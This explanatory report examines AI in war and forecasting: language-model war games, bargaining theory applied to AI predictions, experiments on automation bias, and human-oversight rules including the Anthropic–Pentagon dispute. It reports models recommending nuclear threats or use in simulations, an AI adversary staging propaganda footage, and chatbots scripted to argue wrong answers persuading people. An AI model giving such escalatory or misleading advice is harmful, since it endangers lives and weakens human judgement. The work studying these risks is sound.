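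Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have no way of knowing that the next answer could be different.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may realistically reflect official policy, since some states openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human results to compare with, so their benchmark can show that a model is inconsistent but not that its advice is bad.

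### The debate over what these games prove

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating games between language models as war games is a "category error". The purpose of a war game is to study how people judge and decide under pressure, and the discussion afterwards, when players explain their thinking, is essential. If language models replace the players, the game produces data about the models rather than about people. Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank, and Reddie runs a risk and security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

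They don't find it surprising that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Their private doubts rarely appear in the models' training data.

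This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because models trained on similar texts can behave very differently. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models' choices were close to the humans' at first and diverged in later rounds. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little of the adversarial reasoning that Payne found. The game seems to influence which style of reasoning models use.

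Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 more restrained, until a deadline made restraint look like certain defeat. Panda and Reddie also misdescribe this hypothesis, writing that he links such training to escalation. The 2024 result from Rivera and colleagues fits Payne's hypothesis better than Panda and Reddie's version of it, since the model without such training escalated most. Neither study can prove the hypothesis, because the models differ in other ways too.

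Payne agrees that the games mainly reveal how the models reason. He still hopes the games can become a tool for studying real crises, because models can play thousands of them while experts have time for only a few. He says researchers must first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. This will be difficult for nuclear war, since two nuclear powers have never fought one. Researchers can compare models with people playing games, but those people aren't facing a real war either. Others doing similar work make narrower claims. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says its main aim is not to show that models mirror human decision-makers or states.

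Panda and Reddie are right that a planner can't learn what a human enemy will do from a game between two models. But a staff that asks a model to draft options or play the enemy needs data on how that model behaves. It should run its tests with the same model, prompt and documents that it uses in its work, since the studies above show how much the answers depend on them.

### An AI-run Russia against NATO officers

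*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which acted as Russia. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and it lasted five turns.

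The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the highest going to Putin's regime, and told the model to consider its priorities and the risk of escalation before each move. It also subtracted points for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that presented Norway as the aggressor.

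The attachés found much of this recognisably Russian. Four outside experts on Russia also reviewed the game, and their main criticism was that the AI was too rational. It showed none of the sudden risk-taking, personal threats or fear of humiliation that they associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes the model's caution partly to the game's penalty for escalation. Payne's game is consistent with that explanation, since its rules rewarded escalation and its models escalated. However, the two games used different models, so the rules may not be the only cause of the difference.

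Wolfe proposes giving the AI a profile of the leader, including triggers, such as perceived humiliation, that would make it take greater risks. This would probably make the AI more convincing to experts on Russia, but not necessarily better at predicting what Russia would do. If designers write into the prompt that humiliation leads to escalation, the AI will escalate when humiliated, and the game will have tested only whether it follows instructions. The exercise measured how plausible the AI seemed to experts, and Wolfe acknowledges that the AI's accuracy is hard to check.

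The AI also made factual mistakes. It cited a maritime safety treaty to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas from Russia, although Poland doesn't import any. A supervisor was checking the AI's moves for obvious errors, but both mistakes reached the players.

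The exercise was more useful for what it showed about NATO. The attachés argued over how to rebut the invented legal claim in public, and the staged footage divided them, with some wanting to keep up the pressure and others urging restraint. An alliance can learn from such disagreements even if the real Russia would have acted differently. Panda and Reddie recommend a similar role for language models, in which they help write scenarios, suggest what an adversary might do and analyse the notes afterwards, while people make the decisions that the game is meant to study.

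## Whether better prediction makes war less likely

If two countries trust the same forecast of how a war would end, they have a good reason not to fight it. But armed forces mostly build forecasting tools for their own use and keep the results secret, and a secret forecast can make war more likely.

### Why countries fight when they could make a deal

Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so they would do better to agree to a settlement that reflects its likely outcome. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they often fail to. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war causes losses worth a to A and b to B. On average, A gets p − a from fighting and B gets 1 − p − b, so both prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war.

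Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war against state B (p = 0.6), and fighting would cause losses equal to 0.1 of the disputed good's value for A (a = 0.1) and 0.15 for B (b = 0.15). A prefers peace if its share of the good is above 0.5, and B prefers peace if A's share is below 0.75. Fearon calls the interval between these limits the bargaining range. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.25, so a deal that both prefer to war exists whenever fighting causes losses and both sides agree on p.

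If the two sides disagree about who would win a war, the range of settlements both would accept can disappear. Suppose A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A then wants at least 0.7, and B offers at most 0.65. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, because each side expects to do better in a war than the other side thinks it will. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

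The best argument for forecasting tools is that they could bring the two governments' estimates close enough for a deal. If both trusted a forecast that put A's chance at 65%, A would accept anything above 0.55 and B would offer up to 0.8. They wouldn't have to agree completely, because a deal is possible whenever their estimates differ by less than the total cost of war. The forecast only has to narrow the gap from 30 points to under 25.

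Some historical evidence suggests that better prediction makes war less likely. *Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev, 2025) examines how siege warfare in Western Europe changed after the fall of Constantinople in 1453, when Ottoman cannons wrecked the most sophisticated walls in Europe. It finds that uncertainty about cannons had fuelled conflict and that seeing them work reduced it. The news reached attackers and defenders alike, as a shared forecast would. But the paper's model counts it as peace when a town surrenders because it expects to lose, so a better forecast may simply help the stronger side get its way with less fighting.

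### Which disagreements a machine could settle

Fearon gives three reasons why governments disagree about who would win. Leaders may be carried away by nationalism. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complex. And each side has secrets, such as its war plans or what an ally has promised.

AI could plausibly help with the first two. Fearon suspects that complexity may matter more than secrets. If secrets were the main cause, a leader should conclude that an opponent who refused to back down was stronger than expected, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this.

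But the tools would have to predict who would win if the countries fought, and AI systems have a weak record on conditional forecasts. Such a forecast is also nearly impossible to check if it prevents a war, because when both sides settle, nobody finds out whether it was right.

Disagreements about who would win a war are harder to resolve when they come from secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia and most European observers were confident that Russia would win. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. He had better information, since Japanese spies had studied Russian forces in the region and Japan knew how much its own army had improved. Japan wanted a compromise, but it couldn't persuade Russia by explaining its strength. The Russians had no reason to believe such a claim, and describing its plan of attack would have helped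 them defend against it.

If a government shows a rival an AI forecast of certain victory based on secret data, the rival will suspect a bluff, because a government that expected to lose would also want to show such a forecast. Fearon proves that in his model, announcements a government can make without risk or sacrifice do not change the other side's demands or the risk of war. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already dismissed such talk as "blustering".

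A government that wanted its forecast to be believed would have to reveal its data and methods. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control treaties often fail because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help in a war. This problem looks especially bad for a shared war forecast, because the most useful data are the ones each side most wants to hide. A neutral forecaster could use only public information, but would then miss the secrets that cause much of the disagreement.

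### When knowing more does harm

The argument that free information can't hurt a sensible decision-maker works when she faces the weather, but it can fail when she faces an opponent who knows what information she has. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations she is in, or decline to guess, while an attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. The table shows the defender's payoffs.

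| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2 | 4 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1 | 3 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10 | −10 |

The attacker gets 1 if it chooses L and the defender guesses correctly, or if it chooses R and the defender declines to guess. Otherwise it gets nothing. Without help, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker then chooses R, and the defender gets 3.

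Now she privately learns from an AI which situation she is in. Guessing correctly is better for her than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows this and switches to L, so she gets only 2. She would gain by promising to ignore the AI, but nobody would believe her, because once she has the answer, she does better by using it. The American strategist Thomas Schelling described this problem in 1960.

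Intelligence about an enemy can also raise the risk of war. *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) models a country that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand with no idea of its chance of winning, while its opponent knows the odds. If war costs each side 10% of what is in dispute, the country demands 90% and the risk of war is 80%. The risk is this high because the country knows nothing about its odds and can't negotiate further. Suppose it then receives one report, perhaps from spies or a war game. If the news is bad, it lowers its demand to 70%, but the risk of war rises to 84% because the opponent is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even that.

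After good news, the risk falls to 67%. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk with a report is about 76%, which is lower than without one. In this example, a single report can make war more likely even though having reports makes it less likely on average. Fey shows that with several reports, the risk almost certainly rises in some cases, although enough information eventually removes the risk.

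A government can also use AI to assess its own forces. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, study a country that can pay to learn its own strength secretly before it answers a demand. If learning costs too much, neither side has secrets and there is no war. If learning costs little, the country always learns, and it fights if it turns out to be stronger than the other side assumed when making the demand. War is most likely at intermediate costs, when the side making the demand can't tell whether its opponent has learned anything. If AI steadily lowers the cost of such assessments, this model implies that the risk of war could rise before it falls, and would not return to zero.

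### Cheaper wars and surprise attacks

The width of the bargaining range equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting, so tools that lower those costs narrow the range. If AI reduced A's cost from 0.1 to 0.02 and B's from 0.15 to 0.08, the range would shrink from 0.5–0.75 to 0.58–0.68. A deal would still be possible, but the two sides could now fail to reach one if their estimates of A's chance of winning differed by just over 10 percentage points, rather than by more than 25.

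*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, draws on interviews with senior national security figures. Some warned that AI could make war politically easier to wage and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. The paper also notes that understanding an opponent better can make a country confident of victory and so encourage it to take risks.

A first-strike advantage also narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 50% chance if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets a share of at least 0.6, and B will let it have at most 0.65. Fearon doubts that this causes wars by itself, since the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks it makes other causes more dangerous, because a smaller disagreement can then prevent a deal.

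Better prediction could reduce the advantage of a surprise attack by giving early warning. The best evidence comes from spy satellites. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared satellite ownership with military disputes between 1950 and 2010, and found that countries with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be in disputes with many casualties. They explained in an article for the Lowy Institute that satellites make surprise attacks harder, so most countries are less able to invade others successfully. However, countries with spy satellites also tend to be rich and powerful, and many have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the satellites.

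A warning takes away the advantage of surprise, but it won't stop an attacker who expects to win without it. In an article on the site Good Authority, Early and Gartzke pointed out that Russia had relied on surprise in Ukraine in 2014 but could not carry out a larger invasion covertly. In 2022 Russia invaded openly, despite American warnings.

AI could also make a first strike more tempting. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines being hard to find. If AI helped one side find the other's submarines, the other side could no longer be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack. A government that expects an attack also has a reason to strike first. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union's RYaN programme looked for signs of a nuclear attack, and it could easily have added to Soviet leaders' fear of one.

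### A forecast of decline

Two governments can agree about everything and still go to war if both know that one is getting weaker. Suppose governments A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of income a year, and both value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so all the income from the territory is worth 10 units today. A has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but a credible forecast shows that its chance will fall to 30% from next year. War costs each side a one-time 0.5 units, and the winner keeps the territory permanently.

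If A fights now, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5. If it waits, B can give it at most this year's whole yield of 1. From next year B could get 0.7 × 10 − 0.5, or 6.5, by fighting, so B will never leave A more than 3.5. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.5, or 4.15, to A, less than it gets by fighting now. In Fearon's version the rising country sets the terms, and A would get only 3.25 from peace.

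So A attacks, although a permanent 60–40 split would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, compared with 5.5 and 3.5 from war. B would promise such a split today, but A wouldn't believe it, because B will want more once it is stronger. Greater openness doesn't help, since A attacks because it knows B will grow stronger.

A forecast can cause such a war by making the decline more certain. Suppose A's chance of winning will either fall to 30% or stay at 60%:

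| A's estimate of the chance of decline | Most that A can expect from waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.58 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 6.04 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 4.42 | 5.5 |

Accurate forecasts would start some wars and prevent others, depending on whether leaders had underestimated or overestimated the chance of being attacked. A government that put the chance at 30% could wait, but would attack first if a forecast put it at 90%. A forecast could also calm a government that had put the chance at 60%, by showing that it was really 10%.

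Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that fear of a rival's growing power rarely causes a war on its own. Levy's view fits 1914 better. German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army made them more willing to risk war, but at first they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

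A state could see a rival's progress in AI as a sign of its own coming decline. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders may dismiss the idea of a decisive AI advantage as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But it also argues that they might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining one, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. A convincing forecast of such an advantage may therefore make war more likely by ending leaders' disbelief.

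Pruet and colleagues add that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, but sudden gains would give it a much stronger one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead. It finds this feasible while they are unsure what will happen, but very hard once they are confident that the United States will gain such a lead and use it against them.

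### Duan's analysis

In *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a series of blog posts from a 2021 summer project at Stanford, Duan guessed that AI prediction would gradually make war less likely. She didn't think this would happen because governments shared knowledge of military strength, since she expected them to find new ways to hide information and mislead each other. They may have done this before, by turning to hacking once satellites could watch their territory.

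She expected AI to make war less likely mainly by making agreements easier to reach and enforce. AI could help countries monitor whether others keep their promises, estimate who gains from a deal and work out compensation for those who lose. Countries could then sign short agreements and renegotiate them often. This would widen the bargaining range by making peace more valuable compared with war. The approach seems less useful against preventive war, where the rising country openly demands more once it is stronger rather than cheating in secret.

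Duan also thought AI would probably favour defence over the next 5 to 15 years. She doubted that governments would act on predictions of where an enemy's nuclear weapons were, because they couldn't check the predictions without risking nuclear war. But this restraint depends on leaders insisting on checking, and a leader who trusted a system as overconfident as the Air Force's 2021 targeting tool might think checking was unnecessary.

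Duan expected better information to make war less likely between a great power and a small one, such as the United States and Iran, but to make little difference between two great powers. The United States and Iran have since gone to war. One war can't refute her claim, which was about probabilities and assumed everything else stayed the same. She had also warned that small countries might be less able to keep their behaviour unpredictable, which would make them easier to attack. That warning fits the start of the war better than her main expectation does, but it doesn't fit Iran's ability to keep fighting.

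One reader challenged the series' evidence on accuracy. Duan had written that an algorithm run by Metaculus beat the site's median forecast by 24% on yes-or-no questions, but the reader found an advantage of at most 8%, and none since mid-2018. Duan replied that she had used a version that drew on questions resolved later, a form of lookahead bias. AI forecasters have improved greatly since then, so we can infer little about today's systems from the mistake.

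Another reader objected that leaders sometimes start wars because they personally benefit. A dictator facing unrest at home might use even a lost war to rally support, and he would still have this motive if everyone learned of it from an AI system. Duan largely agreed, and said the effect would depend on how many people had access to such forecasts and whether they trusted them.

### When an accurate forecast doesn't help

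Fearon's model treats each country as a single rational actor, which leaves out leaders who gain at home from war. Fearon says such motives are very important in practice but sets them aside to study other causes of war. In the first example, if war would be worth an extra 0.3 to A's leader at home, he will accept no share below 0.8, while B will offer at most 0.75. They cannot reach a deal, even though both sides agree that A has a 60% chance of winning.

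The model also assumes that the countries can divide what they are fighting over. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian war of 1870 was about which prince would become king of Spain, and the throne could not be divided. If A must get either everything or nothing, its share is 1 or 0. Neither lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so even a perfect forecast doesn't make war less likely.

Fearon thinks the difficulty of dividing what is in dispute is rarely the real obstacle to a deal, because countries can add money or other concessions, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But he accepts that nationalism has made land harder to trade, so a territorial split that looks fair in a model may bring down any government that signs it.

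Statistical studies of whether information prevents conflict have given mixed results. Fey cites one study that found little support for the idea that battles help end wars by showing who is stronger, and another that found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict. Gibilisco and colleagues explain that such studies are hard to interpret because governments choose how much to learn, and the circumstances that make learning worthwhile also affect whether they fight.

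Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that even if Fearon is right, explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads. When both governments can see a war coming, they have a strong reason to bargain to avoid it, so many wars result from something that at least one of them couldn't see. If so, better data will never make the outbreak of war fully predictable.

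## What people do with a machine's advice, and who must decide

Nearly every institution that forecasts or plans with AI promises that people will make the final decision. This protection depends on how well those people can tell good advice from bad, and experiments suggest they often can't. Few binding rules require a person to make the final decision in war.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe machine learning as a cheaper way to make predictions. A decision also needs judgement, which they define as deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

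Suppose software gives an 80% chance that a truck is carrying a missile launcher and a 20% chance that it is carrying a family. One commander thinks killing the family would be twice as bad as letting a launcher escape, and another thinks it would be nine times as bad. If it is k times as bad, striking does less expected harm than waiting only when the chance of a launcher is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 67% for the first commander and 90% for the second, so the first should strike and the second should wait. Central bank boards that weigh unemployment differently can also make opposite choices from the same forecast.

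A much better forecast would end their disagreement, because both would strike at 95% and hold fire at 50%. So accurate prediction makes judgement matter less in any single decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is more convincing when applied to the total amount of judgement needed, since an army that can assess a thousand trucks a day must decide a thousand times whether to strike.

The army could write the 90% threshold into its software and apply it to every truck. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to work only where people can say in advance what they would want in each situation and where the data are good:

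| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Supplies and administration: automate | Targeting: automation risks serious errors |
| Difficult judgement | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people do better |

Setting interest rates is better suited to automation than much of war, where the data are unreliable and allies, politicians and soldiers dispute the goals. A central bank has decades of data and often a numerical inflation target.

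Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, writes that AI cannot make the hardest judgements, such as what is worth killing and dying for. This is more convincing if it means that AI lacks the authority to make them, since nobody elected the model and nobody can vote it out or put it on trial. It is doubtful that AI lacks the ability, because language models playing national leaders readily chose between losing territory and using nuclear weapons.

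### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Relying too much on a machine and wrongly rejecting its advice have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot missile batteries, whose crews normally relied on the automatic settings. The batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, and three people died. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected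 that identification.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to a machine's advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden image whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively, and whether its advice was right.

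Participants switched 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this.

The figures measure switching, though, which is not a mistake when the new answer is correct. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser. The 16% is the least certain figure because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

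Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and did measure errors. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to it was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this skill. The researchers suspect that military training and education about AI explain the gap, but they can't prove it, especially as the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

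They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. The rounds they analysed seem to include those in which the AI merely confirmed the participant's answer, because their number is close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser. Participants who were already right had nothing to reject, so the 45% may not show a worrying amount of distrust.

### Advice that argues back

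A language model can also argue for its recommendation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes. The researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

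In one experiment, when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one was no more persuasive, at 38%. In another experiment, people followed a chatbot's advice more often than a human's (83% versus 65%).

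Economic forecasters get better feedback than officers who choose targets. Forecasters learn within months roughly how fast the economy grew, but a damage report can confirm that a missile hit a building without showing that the building was labelled correctly in the database.

Bad advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about obscure details in films. The researchers chose these questions because their AI nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

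Small payments for accuracy helped only a little. In a third experiment, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer. Those with AI advice declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Showing people the advice unasked had much the same effect as letting them request it.

These experiments don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers picked questions on which it fails. The loss of "I don't know" as an answer is still a concern for a military staff or a central bank, because the best response to a doubtful forecast is often to wait for more information.

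### When people make the machine worse

People accept a lot of bad advice from machines, but a study led from the University of Michigan suggests that encouraging them to overrule machines more often can backfire. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three investors with business-school training and about 20 language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They recorded all the predictions before the campaigns ended.

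The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would average 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Merging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the score to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check on a better forecaster mostly adds errors.

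The study doesn't firmly establish this trap. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor never saw Gemini's reasoning or had a chance to challenge it. They also chose the best model after the outcomes were known, which a real investment firm can't do. When they repeated the test with 26 other projects, the models that had done well the first time tended to do well again, but their order changed considerably.

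The managers' poor score is misleading too. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. Most of the managers' errors were in ranking mediocre projects, and those errors hardly matter to someone looking for a few big successes. Choosing the right measure of accuracy therefore requires judging which errors matter.

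Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied people who worked with AI while forecasting real events. They answered questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and Ming then sorted those with AI access by how they had used it:

| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly copied the AI | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
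| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | – | 0.055 |

Those who used AI to check their own guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. But this was a pilot, and participants worked in teams of three, so each group of nine could represent as few as three teams. Each team had its own random set of ten questions, so a hard set could explain part of a bad score. The overall average is more reliable, and it supports the Michigan result. People with AI scored about 0.136, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone.

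### How both findings can hold

People can accept too much of a machine's bad advice and still make it less accurate by interfering. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of an AI's errors but also overrules 10% of its correct answers:

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 81% |
| 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 88.5% |

The reviewer behaves the same way each time. With the most accurate AI, she accepts 40% of its errors, which is automation bias. She also overrules enough of its many correct answers to lower the overall accuracy.

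In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average across 106 experiments, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. In one study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved weaker AI than institutions use now.

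A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose the 95% accurate system recommends 1,000 targets, and the reviewer stops 30 of the 50 wrong strikes but also cancels 95 correct ones. Anyone who thinks a wrong strike is more than about three times as bad as a missed target should keep her. For a GDP nowcast, where overestimating by 0.2 points is about as bad as underestimating by 0.2 points, a reviewer who made changes like these would just make the forecast worse.

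### When the check exists only on paper

The reviewer also needs time, which may be short in a campaign as fast as the one against Iran. An officer who takes 20 minutes to check a target properly can check 24 in eight hours. If software recommends 240, he can spend two minutes on each, or check one in ten and approve the rest unread, and in both cases the institution can truthfully report that a human approved them all.

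People are less likely to check a machine's advice carefully when the machine is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Sometimes people make the important decision long before anyone reviews a particular recommendation. According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets suggested by Lavender, a system that searches for suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made one judgement that covered a large number of cases.

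An institution can test whether its staff really check a machine's recommendations by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of bags.

### Who is responsible

People may check a machine's advice more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the software.

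The Australian National University led a project from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's defence department, on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. Its leader, Toni Erskine, warns that leaders may come to treat AI as though it could bear responsibility for such a decision. She also fears that one confident prediction could make a war look more clearly permissible than it is. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, she recommends that governments state explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible. She also wants software to remind users of its limits.

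Clear responsibility makes it harder for leaders to blame the software afterwards. The reminders may help less, since in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who took part in the Australian project, thinks a state that attacks because of an AI error would probably have broken international law unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another recognised excuse. The law hasn't settled what counts as reasonable reliance on software. She advises governments to say publicly what standard of care they accept. She also wants their contracts to give them a clear view of a system's data, training and limits, because a government that didn't know how a system worked would struggle to show that it had relied on it reasonably.

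### What the rules require

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check that either country complies. It also doesn't cover the advice leaders receive. A president with sole control of a launch could still order one because an AI system falsely reported incoming missiles. Benjamin Zala, another researcher in the Australian project, therefore treats AI in early warning as a separate danger from automated launch and recommends limits on how leaders use such warnings.

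For other weapons, the main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and because it covers weapons, it largely leaves out software such as Maven that recommends targets to people. A separate, nonbinding political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges armed forces to train personnel to reduce automation bias.

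The European Union's AI Act is stricter but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, developers must make human oversight possible and help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Forecasting inflation is not on the high-risk list, so these rules don't normally apply to a central bank's forecasting model either.

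Central banks leave interest-rate decisions to people mainly because the law assigns those decisions to a board, whose members have to defend their votes. A board can overrule its model, as the Czech central bank's board did in 2022, and everyone knows who made the decision. Boards are also well placed to check a model's advice because they have time to deliberate and soon see new data on the economy. But they can check the final decision better than the forecast behind it, since members may have no independent estimate to compare with the one their staff and software give them.

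### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law sets few limits, the company that makes an AI system may try to set them by contract. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allowed it to bar military contractors from using Anthropic's products, a much stronger step than switching to another supplier.

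Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California found one invalid and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

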